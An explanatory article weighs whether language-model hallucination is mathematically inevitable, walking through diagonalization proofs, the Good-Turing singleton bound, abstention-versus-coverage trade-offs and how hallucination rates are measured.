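# Is Language Model Hallucination Mathematically Inevitable or an Artifact of Training Incentives?

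## What is a hallucination, and what would make it inevitable?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. They sometimes give a false answer as fluently and confidently as a true one, which researchers call a hallucination. Researchers disagree about whether better engineering could eliminate hallucinations or whether some are mathematically inevitable.

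The disagreement reached a wide public in September 2025, when three researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one at Georgia Tech published a theory of where hallucinations come from. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary released with the paper, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and replies that they are not, because a language model can abstain when it is uncertain. Much of the press nevertheless took the paper as an admission that hallucinations are inevitable. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, an essay first published in The Conversation, described them as "mathematically inevitable", and The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* made the same claim in its title. Illinois Tech Library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* advised students to check facts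 because hallucinations "are inevitable".

The press reading had a basis in the same summary, where OpenAI wrote that accuracy will never reach 100% because some real questions are unanswerable. heise online's *OpenAI Paper*, a German report with "Hallucinations apparently unavoidable" in its headline, quoted that sentence. But imperfect accuracy does not imply hallucination. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly may have stated something false about the other 10%, or it may have answered "I don't know" to all of them, a possibility heise online raised at the end of its report. The paper itself, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), limits the claim of inevitability to base models in a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models".

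This was still unclear in 2026. In March, Storchan's *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* paired a French translation of OpenAI's summary with a commentary describing hallucinations as inherent to the models' statistical architecture. A month later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They call errors on rarely mentioned facts "unavoidable" in a model's first stage of training, and a page later they deny that hallucination is an inherent deficiency of language models. Both statements can be true, but only if their terms are defined carefully.

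### Errors, abstentions and hallucinations

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. For their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The answers are plausible because any of those dates could be someone's birthday. "Error" is a broader term that also covers misspellings, which don't deceive anyone and which large models seldom make.

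Missing knowledge is only one source of hallucinations. When the same researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the word, spelled out in the question, has only 1. Researchers call a falsehood intrinsic if it contradicts the prompt, and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world.

Sometimes the error comes from the source. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the generated answer that appears with Google's search results, repeated as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a commentary on misinformation research, opens with this case. Whether it counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Some researchers reserve the word for statements with no basis in the training data or the prompt, which might exclude the bee claim because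 the system had a document to cite. The claim does count if a hallucination is any false statement. Kalai and colleagues avoid this choice by assuming that the training data contains no errors, so a false statement cannot have a basis in it.

Abstention means declining to answer, by saying "I don't know" or by asking for more context. For the Nature version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was a closed-end fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the letters came from, though a sensible human assistant would have.

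A chatbot can hedge to varying degrees instead of answering outright or abstaining. If it says "I would guess September" and is wrong, strictly speaking it has not hallucinated, because it didn't present the guess as true. Most tests don't capture this difference, because they sort responses only into correct, wrong and (sometimes) abstained, and count the hedged guess as wrong. Kalai and colleagues call this sorting deliberately simple. It also treats all mistakes as equal, although an invented meaning for an acronym does much less harm than an invented figure for how many people a lift can carry.

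### From base model to chatbot

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A phone keyboard does this on a tiny scale when it suggests "tomorrow" after "see you". The training data contains only examples of what people write, with no labels marking sentences as true or false.

Pretraining produces a base model. When a base model has to continue the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it is in much the same position as someone who has read ten thousand obituaries and must now write one for a stranger. That person will get the tone and the order of the paragraphs right, and will include a date of birth because obituaries have one, even without knowing the real date.

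Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, using human feedback or reinforcement learning (training by reward). It corrects the model's answers and can teach it when to say that it doesn't know. Almost everyone who uses a chatbot is using a post-trained model, so a theorem about base models does not apply to ChatGPT without a further argument. A Live Science essay omits that argument. It correctly reports a lower bound on the errors of base models, but then cites as confirmation three wrong birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from DeepSeek-V3 through its chatbot app, which uses a post-trained model.

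A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster, which they take from the statistician Dawid. If it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, she is calibrated at that level. Probabilities can be calibrated while carrying almost no information. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, even though her forecasts are useless. A model that assigns a probability of 1/365 to each day of the year when asked for a stranger's birthday is also calibrated.

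The outcome then depends on how the system uses the 1/365 probability. A base model that samples from its probabilities will pick some date and almost always be wrong. An assistant could instead treat the low probability as a reason to say "I don't know". This explains the remark in the Nature paper that a well-behaved assistant should be "poorly calibrated". Kalai and colleagues are referring to how closely the model's output matches the text it learned from. An assistant that says "I don't know" where that text gives a date matches it less closely, but is a better assistant as a result. Whether the assistant would give an honest figure if asked how sure it was is a separate question.

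### Three hallucination rates from one test

Suppose that two models, A and B, take the same test of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 57 |
| Wrong | 10 | 37 |
| Abstained | 40 | 6 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 37% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 17% | 39% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 20% | 86% |

B has the higher accuracy, meaning correct answers as a share of all questions. It also hallucinates more than A, by a factor of nearly four, a little over two, or more than four, depending on which of the last three rows is used. Each of those rows could be called "the hallucination rate".

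OpenAI equates the rate of hallucination with the error share, which is wrong answers divided by all questions. For a user who already has an answer, it is more useful to divide wrong answers by answers given, which measures how often such an answer is false. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a widely used test of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, divides wrong answers by all the questions a model did not answer correctly, whether it answered wrongly, answered partially or did not attempt them. The aim is to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it did not know.

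That last measure can give odd results in extreme cases. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and gets the hundredth wrong has a hallucination rate of 100%, because it did not abstain on the only question it could not answer. A model that gets nothing right, answers ten questions wrong and abstains on the other ninety has a rate of 10%. If we count only the answers given, the two models have error rates of 1% and 100%. Both measures are valid, but the first shows how often a model answers when it doesn't know, while the second shows how often its answers are wrong. A company can usually choose one of the three measures that favors its new model.

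The same thing happens with real models. OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. Errors fell by about two thirds as a share of all questions, but only from 76% to 54% as a share of answers given. On the Artificial Analysis definition, the rate fell from 99% to 33%.

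Tom's Guide's *Study finds ChatGPT-5 is wrong about 1 in 4 times* seems to have taken its headline from the 26% error rate. If so, it presented one small model's result on one test as a fact about ChatGPT. The 26% is also a share of all questions, and the same table shows that the model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

### Four things "inevitable" can mean

The other ambiguous word is "inevitable". It can stand for at least four claims, and a pocket calculator is enough to tell them apart.

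The weakest claim is that the model errs on at least one input. A calculator that got one sum in billions wrong would satisfy this claim, yet people would still consider it reliable enough to use.

One can also claim that the model errs on infinitely many inputs, but this may make no difference in practice. A calculator that gets every sum of more than a thousand digits wrong fails on infinitely many sums, none of which a shopkeeper will ever enter.

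The shopkeeper would care about the claim that errors occur at a positive rate on the questions people ask, such as one sum in fifty at the till. Unlike the claims about existence and infinity, this claim depends on the distribution of questions, which varies with who is asking, so a result for one distribution may not hold for another.

The last claim is that errors remain even when abstention is allowed. Many pocket calculators abstain by showing an "E" when a result does not fit on the display. For them, the claim would be that a calculator that can show an "E" must still sometimes show a wrong number. This claim changes what counts as a failure rather than simply strengthening the other claims, and it can be added to any of them. One can claim that errors occur on some input despite the option to abstain, or that they occur at a positive rate despite it.

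Published arguments address some of these claims more than others. Proofs from computability theory, the best known of which is by Xu and colleagues (2024), use diagonalization to construct infinitely many inputs on which a given model must fail. They do not establish how often the model fails.

Kalai and Vempala's statistical bound does concern the rate of hallucination, for calibrated base models, and in 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended it to training data that already contain "I don't know". They therefore claim that these base models make errors at a positive rate even when they can abstain. They deny that this is true of language models in general, because models can lose their calibration in post-training. To explain why assistants still hallucinate when the mathematics doesn't require it, they argue that models keep guessing because most tests reward a guess over an abstention.

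*Why Language Models Hallucinate* denies that hallucination is inevitable and offers as a counterexample a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system never hallucinates, which refutes the bare claim that errors must remain even when abstention is allowed, but a program that prints "I don't know" to every question would refute it equally well. The claim becomes interesting only when combined with a demand for coverage, the share of questions that a system answers instead of abstaining. The same issue arises in an article published by IMD, a business school, which calls hallucination a "Gödelian inevitability" but makes a large exception for a system that says "I don't know", which it describes as consistent and incomplete.

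There may be drawbacks besides lost answers. Vempala, one of the researchers behind the 2025 paper, had earlier told Scientific American, for *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, that uncalibrated models might write formulaically and repeat themselves more than people do. Other theorists have proved trade-offs between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. On the other hand, knowing when to abstain may be fairly easy. In an example from OpenAI, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

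Even the Live Science essay's argument depends on coverage. The essay grants that reducing hallucinations along the lines of the paper "wouldn't be difficult", but objects that people would leave ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to 30% of their queries, and that estimating uncertainty for millions of queries a day costs too much. These objections concern customer behavior and computing costs, which no theorem about base models addresses.

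## Does computability theory show that every language model must hallucinate?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) gives the best-known proof that every language model must hallucinate. It treats a language model as a function from one string of text to another, and uses a nineteenth-century argument to show that no such function can be right about everything. The proof is short and sound, but its implications for chatbots are much less clear because it depends on an unusually broad definition of hallucination.

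### Language models as computable functions

A function is computable if there is a program that stops on every input and outputs the right value. Addition is computable, but Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the halting problem is not, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A trained language model is itself a program that stops on every prompt, so the function it carries out, from prompts to replies, is computable. Xu and colleagues assume almost nothing else about the model. They ignore its architecture, its size and the randomness in how chatbots choose words, so their theorems also cover models that nobody has built yet.

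They also need a definition of truth, which is extremely hard to give for ordinary language, so they work in what they call a formal world. It consists of a function f, the ground truth, which assigns exactly one correct output to every input string. The model can train on any finite number of pairs of inputs and correct outputs, for any finite amount of time. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

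This definition covers far more than plausible falsehoods. One of the paper's sample training pairs is the question "Is shark a fish or mammal?" with the output "Fish." Under the definition, the replies "A shark is a fish" and "I don't know" are both wrong outputs. The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that fails on one input from one that fails on all of them.

### The diagonal argument

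The proof uses diagonalization, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. It starts from a list of models, which may be infinite as long as a program can generate it. One such list contains every model whose running time stays below some polynomial in the length of the prompt, such as its square or cube. According to Xu and colleagues, all current language models belong on this list. Each stage of a model's training gets its own entry, because training changes the model. The proof also numbers the inputs and records every output in a grid, with a row for each entry and a column for each input. The table shows the top left corner of such a grid, with numbers as outputs for simplicity.

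| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 6 | **9** | 2 |
| Model 3 | 5 | 7 | **0** |
| Ground truth for the first theorem | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Ground truth for the second theorem | 5 | 10 | 3 |

The ground truth for the first theorem comes from adding 1 to each entry on the diagonal. Model 1 outputs 4 for input 1, so the correct output is 5. Model 2 outputs 9 for input 2, so the correct output is 10. Model 3 is right about input 1 but wrong about input 3. Every model is wrong about the input that shares its number. The ground truth is computable because a program can generate the list as far as the relevant row, run that model and add 1. This proves the first theorem, that for any list of models a program can generate, there is a computable ground truth about which every model on the list is wrong at least once, at every stage of training.

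Xu and colleagues' second theorem is that every model makes infinitely many errors, not just one. To prove it, they change the rule so that the correct output for input n differs from the outputs of the first n models. One way is to add 1 to the largest of those outputs. For input 3, the first three models output 1, 2 and 0, so the correct output becomes 3. Model 1 was right about input 3 under the old rule, but is now wrong about every input. Model 2 is wrong about every input from 2 onwards, and the millionth model about every input from 1,000,000 onwards.

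The third theorem extends the result to any computable model, including those too slow for the polynomial list. No program can list all the computable functions that stop on every input, because the diagonal of such a list would be a computable function missing from it. So the proof takes one model at a time, treats it as a very short list, and applies the first two theorems to it. Each model therefore gets its own ground truth that it is wrong about. No single computable ground truth f would work for every model, because a program that computes f is a model that is never wrong about f. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, later constructed a single ground truth that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs, so no program can compute it.

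A model therefore cannot eliminate hallucination by checking its own answers, because the model and its check together form another computable function, and the third theorem applies to that function too. The same is true of a group of models that vote on an answer.

### What later papers add

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the first two theorems and adds other kinds of limits. (Its proof of the second theorem contains a slip. It matches input k with model number k mod (k + 1), which is always k, so it establishes only one failure for each model. The construction described above doesn't have this problem.) The paper's most useful addition concerns the halting problem. Suppose a model must answer yes or no when asked whether a program will stop. If it erred on only finitely many programs, adding a table of correct answers for those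 programs would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So the model errs on infinitely many programs. Unlike in the diagonal argument, the ground truth here is the same for every model.

Mohsin and colleagues' other limits concern capacity. A model with a finite description cannot reproduce a function that needs a longer one, so it cannot hold an unlimited stock of arbitrary facts. This is hard to dispute, but a model that lacks a fact could still admit it. They acknowledge a similar option for the halting problem, where refusing to answer "reveals incompleteness" and answering leads to hallucination. They add that users naturally ask such questions, for example whether a loop in their code will terminate. But Turing's theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs, and people can settle the question for many of the loops they write.

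The original diagonal argument applies to models that always give the same reply to the same prompt. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that choose their outputs at random. For each model, the paper takes the input that shares the model's number and declares the model's most likely output on that input incorrect. The model then errs on that input at least as often as it produces that output. This guarantee can be very weak, because if there are a million possible outputs, the most likely one may have a probability of only one in a million.

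They treat a refusal as a failure too. They illustrate the diagonal argument with the prompt "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating" and count silence as not completing the task, but no person could complete it either. Another example asks the model to recite a particular paragraph of *1984* word for word. That is a fair test of capacity, but a model that doesn't have the text can decline without making anything up.

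Shi and colleagues also offer a way out, which they call the oracle escape. In computability theory, an oracle is an outside source that a program can consult and that is always right. They use it to model retrieval, in which a chatbot looks things up before it replies. They prove that a model with an oracle never hallucinates on a ground truth on which every model without one does. The proof works because they define the ground truth as whatever the oracle outputs, so a model that copies the oracle cannot be wrong. Real sources can be wrong. Google's AI Overview had a source when it repeated the April Fool's story about bees that power computers.

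Xu and colleagues exempt models that use search engines or calculators from their third theorem, arguing that such tools supply information about the ground truth beyond the training examples. They leave open how well this works at scale. The exemption makes sense for a ground truth fixed in advance. But if the tool is a program, the model and the tool together form one computable function, and the diagonal argument yields a new ground truth on which that function fails.

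### A ground truth chosen after the answers

These diagonal proofs all depend on the freedom to choose the ground truth after seeing what the models output. Consider a machine that adds two numbers without error. Given 3 and 8, it outputs 11. If we now choose multiplication as the ground truth, the correct output is 24, and the machine "hallucinates" on nearly every pair of numbers, though it isn't faulty. The theorems show that for every model there is some function it does not compute, but not whether anyone wants it to compute that function.

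Xu and colleagues argue that their result carries over to the real world because the formal world is part of it, so a model that must fail in the simple setting must also fail in the complicated one. That would follow if the simple setting had one fixed ground truth that real users also care about, but the function each model fails to match is built from that model's own outputs.

Their theorem about rankings shows how this works. A model learns how some items rank, say films by popularity or events by date. It then has to rank two new items. Whichever order it gives, the proof defines the opposite order as correct. No training example mentions the new items, so the only sensible reply is "I don't know". In an experiment based on this theorem, Xu and colleagues accept "unknown" for items that the prompt hasn't mentioned, although their definition of hallucination doesn't allow that answer.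 All five models they tried still failed. Some replied "unknown" to the claim that x comes before y and "true" to the claim that y comes before x.

Their appendix also contains a positive theorem. For any list of functions that a program can generate, some model can learn every function on the list from finitely many examples, with no errors left. One simple way is to adopt the first function on the list that fits all the examples so far. If some function on such a list correctly answers the questions people ask, hallucination is avoidable in principle, even under the broad definition. No model can learn every computable function, but no one requires a chatbot to do that.

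Xu and colleagues also name some hard problems that are not rigged in this way. One is to list all strings of a given length made from the letters a and b. The number of strings doubles with each extra letter, so any model whose running time is bounded by a polynomial must fail once the strings are long enough. Between December 2023 and May 2024, they tested five models on this task, including two versions of GPT-4, with a prompt that told the models not to answer with a script. Every model failed at a length of seven letters or less.

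It seems unlikely that the theorem explains these failures. There are only 128 such strings of seven letters, or 896 characters in total, and each model could handle much longer text. The theory predicts that models will eventually fail to list the strings, but the same five models also failed to pick out the fifth character of a 256-character string, a task the appendix classes as learnable. The experiments are therefore better evidence about those particular models than about computability. The theorem does apply to very long strings, but a model could reply that the list is too long to print, which would be a hallucination only under the formal definition.

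### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

The second theorem implies infinitely many errors, but those errors can still be rare. Suppose that users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. The infinitely many questions after the twentieth together make up less than one in a million queries, so a model that fails on all of them would look nearly perfect. The diagonal ground truth allows for such models if they are far enough down the list. For example, a model in row 21 can answer the first twenty questions correctly.

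Suzuki and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They assume only that each input has at least one acceptable output, and they allow it to have several. The ground truth can otherwise be anything, including a function that no program can compute, and users' prompts can follow any probability distribution. Under these assumptions, there is a training procedure that, with enough data, pushes the probability of a hallucination below any chosen level. It may fail if the training examples are unrepresentative, but more data can make the chance of that arbitrarily small too.

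The theorem requires enough training examples, with prompts drawn independently from the same distribution as the prompts users will later enter, and with only acceptable outputs. Calculating in advance how many examples are enough also requires a lower bound on the share of prompts that fall within each length. The theorem is compatible with the diagonal argument. The trained model still errs on infinitely many inputs if the ground truth is the one built to defeat it, but users rarely enter those inputs.

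The procedure in the proof is rote memorization: it stores every training prompt with its output and returns a blank for any prompt it hasn't seen. With enough data, nearly everything a user types has already occurred in training. But with 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ different strings of just 20 characters, and the proof requires more training examples than that to cover prompts of that length. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, under assumptions as weak as theirs, every procedure needs an amount of data that grows exponentially with prompt length. If the training set is too small, then for any procedure there is some ground truth and some distribution of prompts on which it is wrong at least half of the time on average. Real models need far less data because they can exploit regularities in language, which the theorem leaves out by design.

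The result is therefore better read as a rebuttal than as a prediction about actual products. The diagonal argument is compatible with an arbitrarily low error rate, so it cannot explain why chatbots make mistakes often enough for people to notice. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that the cause must be in the data or the algorithm, which seems right as long as "algorithm" includes limits on computing time, as they say it does. They are less firm about whether rare errors matter. They compare such errors to the tiny risk of losing information that engineers accept in data compression, but concede that other fields may be less tolerant. Xu and colleagues do not claim to have derived an error rate, and they list the risk of hallucination on real problems as something that still needs measuring.

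### What a system that never errs must leave unanswered

When the memorizing procedure fails, it returns a blank, so it never states anything false. This property isn't part of the theorem about the procedure. The database-and-calculator system from OpenAI's 2025 paper avoids falsehoods in much the same way, by replying "I don't know" to any question it can't handle. Under the definition that Xu and colleagues use, this system still hallucinates on almost every input, so the two papers disagree here more about the meaning of "hallucination" than about mathematics.

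Xu and colleagues grant that a model that always abstains never hallucinates, but they say that a model that answers any question outside its training data "will hallucinate in some formal world". For the calculator, this would have to be a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11, and it is hard to see why a user should worry about such a world.

A better version of the argument uses only facts about our own world, such as what a given program outputs on a given input. These facts are the same for everyone. Let g be any program that answers questions, always stops, may abstain, and never gives a wrong answer. From g we can build another program, D, whose input is the text of some program p. D runs g on the question "What does p output when its input is its own text?" If g answers 0, D outputs 1. In every other case, including when g abstains, D outputs 0.

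When D runs on its own text, it first runs g on the question of what D outputs for that input. There are three possibilities.

| What g answers about D | What D outputs | Is g wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, or anything else except an abstention | 0 | Yes |
| "I don't know" | 0 | No |

Since g never gives a wrong answer, it must abstain. The question still has a correct answer, because g always stops, so D also stops and outputs 0.

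g cannot find the answer by running D, because D begins by running g on the same question, so g would have to run D again, endlessly. Since g always stops, it must break off at some point. Anybody else can run D, wait for g to abstain, and read off the 0. They could add this answer to g's database, but the enlarged system is a new program with a D of its own. Adding unused lines to D also gives infinitely many different programs on which the original g must abstain.

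The argument therefore limits g's coverage but doesn't force g to give a false answer. People who trust g can prove the answer that g can't give, without running anything. They assume that g never errs, so it must abstain on this question, which means D outputs 0. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) shows, in a closely related result, that if a system never makes a false claim and people assume as much, then there are problems that a human can easily and provably solve but the system cannot.

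*Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) states the trade-off between abstention and coverage in general terms, and counts only a wrong definite answer as a hallucination. Two groups of programs illustrate the idea, those that output 1 when run on their own text and those that output 0. A program can list the members of each group by running all programs side by side and noting which ones stop and what they output. Yet no program that always stops can answer "1" for every member of the first group and "0" for every member of the second, even if it is allowed any answer for programs in neither group. This is because D belongs to one of the groups, and any program proposed for the task either gets D wrong or leaves it unanswered. Mathematicians call two such groups computably inseparable.

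Imamura proves that a computable system that always stops and never errs cannot cover both groups of a computably inseparable pair. The proof is short. If a system did cover both, its answers would give a computable way to separate the groups, which contradicts the definition of the pair. Imamura offers the theorem as a clearer way to connect old results with the debate about hallucination, and claims no new result in computability theory.

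The example in Imamura's paper is less contrived than D. It uses a consistent formal theory of arithmetic to which Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. Some statements have a proof in the theory, some have a disproof, and some have neither. The first two groups are computably inseparable, which means that no computable system that always stops can answer yes to every statement with a proof and no to every statement with a disproof, whatever it does with the rest. If such a system never errs, it has to abstain on some statement that has a proof or a disproof.

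Much depends on requiring the system to stop. A program could search through all possible proofs until it found either a proof or a disproof of a statement. It would never make a mistake and would eventually settle everything that the theory can settle. But on a statement with neither a proof nor a disproof, it would search forever, and the user could not tell whether an answer was still to come. A program that always stopped and said "I don't know" in such cases would also give up on some statements that a longer search would have settled.

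Imamura says that the theorem describes the worst case and yields no error rates, so it can't be used to estimate how much coverage a system loses in practice. A question like the one about D contains a complete copy of the system that has to answer it. For the version of GPT-3.5 that Xu and colleagues tested, what they give as 175 billion parameters would have to fit into a prompt with room for about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The obstacle does not arise in some parts of mathematics, such as Presburger arithmetic, which covers whole numbers with addition but no multiplication and has a procedure that correctly decides every statement. The procedure's running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement, so a chatbot would still have to abstain on long statements because it would not have enough time to decide them.

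Most questions people ask chatbots are even further from these limits. A table of everyone's birthday is finite, so a program can store it and look up any entry, and nothing in computability theory prevents a model from getting every birthday right. If a model gets birthdays wrong, the explanation has to come from how it learned.

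## Why does learning from text alone produce false statements?

A base model learns to predict text, and a good prediction doesn't have to be true. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) illustrate this with a made-up post about Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Such posts are common, so a phone keyboard trained on them makes a good prediction when it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same program writes whole posts, it will describe lunches that almost certainly never happened.

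The program is working as designed when it does this, because it writes by sampling from the same probabilities that make it a good predictor. Kalai and Vempala asked how often such a program must write something false, even under the most favorable conditions they could set. They assumed that the training documents contain no errors and at most one fact each, that the documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change, and that the program writes without a prompt.

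Kalai and Vempala's argument covers only arbitrary facts, which a model can't infer from other facts in its training data. What someone ate last Tuesday is usually arbitrary, although they exclude people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. The fact that 572 is smaller than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn to compare numbers. They also assume that false statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that all statements missing from the training data look equally likely to be true.

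Under these assumptions, they prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

The singleton rate is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data, and n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if there are far more possible falsehoods than facts and the training set is large. So if half of all lunch posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, about half of the lunch posts written by a calibrated model should be false.

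A model is calibrated in this sense if, within each group of statements to which it gives roughly the same probability, that probability matches on average how often those statements appear in human writing. The two figures may still be far apart for any one statement, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over a stranger's 365 possible birthdays still counts as calibrated.

### Estimating what the training data left out

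The link between facts found only once and the rate of falsehoods comes from a statistical method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, 20 of them of species she has seen only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that her next sighting will be a new species is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

To see why, pick one sighting from the log at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been a new species if no other sighting in the log is of the same species, which is true of 20 of the 100 sightings. If the sightings are independent, her next one is about as likely to be a new species as the one we picked. The method is very accurate for large samples. According to the supplement to the Nature paper, the estimate exceeds the true chance by at most 1/N on average, where N is the number of observations.

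For a language model, the sightings are statements of facts in the training data, and the new species are facts that the training data lack. The number of facts found only once indicates how much is missing altogether. The model may have memorized all of these facts, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The singleton rate is also a share of mentions, not of distinct facts. If a training set mentions Einstein's birthday 92 times and eight other people's birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 8%, although eight of the nine birthdays appear only once. OpenAI's 2025 paper is imprecise about this. It describes a rate of 20% as 20% of birthday facts appearing once, and concludes that base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Both percentages should count each birthday in proportion to how often it comes up. The error rate a user sees therefore depends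 on whose birthdays they ask about, from almost zero for Einstein to possibly far more than 20% for people known only from their obituaries.

### Using a writer as a judge

Kalai and Vempala's theorem leaves out prompts and the option of saying "I don't know". The 2026 Nature paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* includes both. It also covers errors beyond those about arbitrary facts, by comparing generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a text is valid.

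In a task the paper calls "Is-It-Valid" (IIV), a judge labels single statements as valid or as errors. For example, "There are 2 Ds in LADDER" is valid, and "There is 1 G in CAT" is an error. Half of the test consists of valid statements, in the same proportions as in the text the model learns from. The other half consists of errors, all equally likely to appear.

Any language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every text. We simply count a text as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, and as rejected otherwise. With the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, Kalai and colleagues prove that

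err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The table defines each symbol and gives its value for one simple case. In this case, a base model has to state the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in its training data, and it gives each of the 365 dates the same probability.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the stranger's birthday |
|---|---|---|
| V, with size \|V\| | The set of valid texts | The true date, so 1 |
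| E, with size \|E\| | The set of plausible errors | The wrong dates, so 364 |
| p | How often each text occurs in the kind of writing the model learns from | 1 for the true date, 0 for the others |
| q | The probability the model gives to each text | 1/365 for every date |
| err | The probability that the model writes an error | 364/365, or 99.726% |
| err_iiv | The share of the test that the model misjudges | 1/2 |
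| T | The texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/\|E\| | None, since 1/365 is less than 1/364 |
| δ | The difference between q(T) and p(T), the total shares of T in the model's output and in real text | 0 |

The model rejects every date, so it misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half of the test. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.725%, and the actual rate is barely higher.

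The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's only mistake is to accept errors. Errors make up half of the test in equal shares, so each one accounts for 1/(2|E|) of it. But the model gives each accepted error a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. So the probability that the model writes an error from above the threshold is at least twice the share of the test that the judge gets wrong there.

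Below the threshold, the judge's only mistakes are valid texts that it rejects. Valid texts make up the other half of the test, so doubling these mistakes as a share of the whole test gives the share of real text that falls below the threshold. The model's output falls there about as often, with a difference of δ. Little of this output can be valid, at most |V|/|E| in total, because there are at most |V| valid texts below the threshold and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the results for the two sides of the threshold gives the inequality.

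The proof is nearly the same with prompts, except that |V| becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt and |E| becomes the smallest number of wrong replies to any prompt.

A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the inequality accounts for this through δ. If people who write about the stranger always give a date, "I don't know" has a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in real text. That makes δ equal to 1, and the lower bound on the error rate falls below zero. Suppose instead that these writers admit half of the time that they don't know the date. A calibrated model will then abstain half of the time and guess a date the other half, so it will still be wrong in almost 50% of cases. Adding "I don't know" to the training data therefore doesn't get rid of the errors.

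A large δ means that a model is miscalibrated, which removes the guarantee that it will make errors but doesn't make it truthful. If the correct date isn't 1 January, a model that always answers "1 January" also has a δ of 1, and it is wrong every time.

### Why training keeps the miscalibration small

The argument matters because pretraining gives base models a reason to be calibrated. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, which is the average, over all pieces of real text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece. The penalty is high when the model gives a low probability to something people do write.

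Suppose that the texts above the threshold make up 60% of real text, but the model gives them a total probability of 70%, so that δ is 0.1. Now imagine a dial that multiplies the probability of each of these texts by a number s and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. As the dial turns, the cross-entropy changes as

−p(T) × log s + log(s × q(T) + 1 − q(T))

At s = 1, where the dial changes nothing, the slope of this expression is q(T) − p(T), or 0.1. Because the slope is positive, turning the dial down a little lowers the cross-entropy, so training hasn't finished. The size of this slope is exactly δ, and the slope must be zero at a minimum, so δ must be zero there too.

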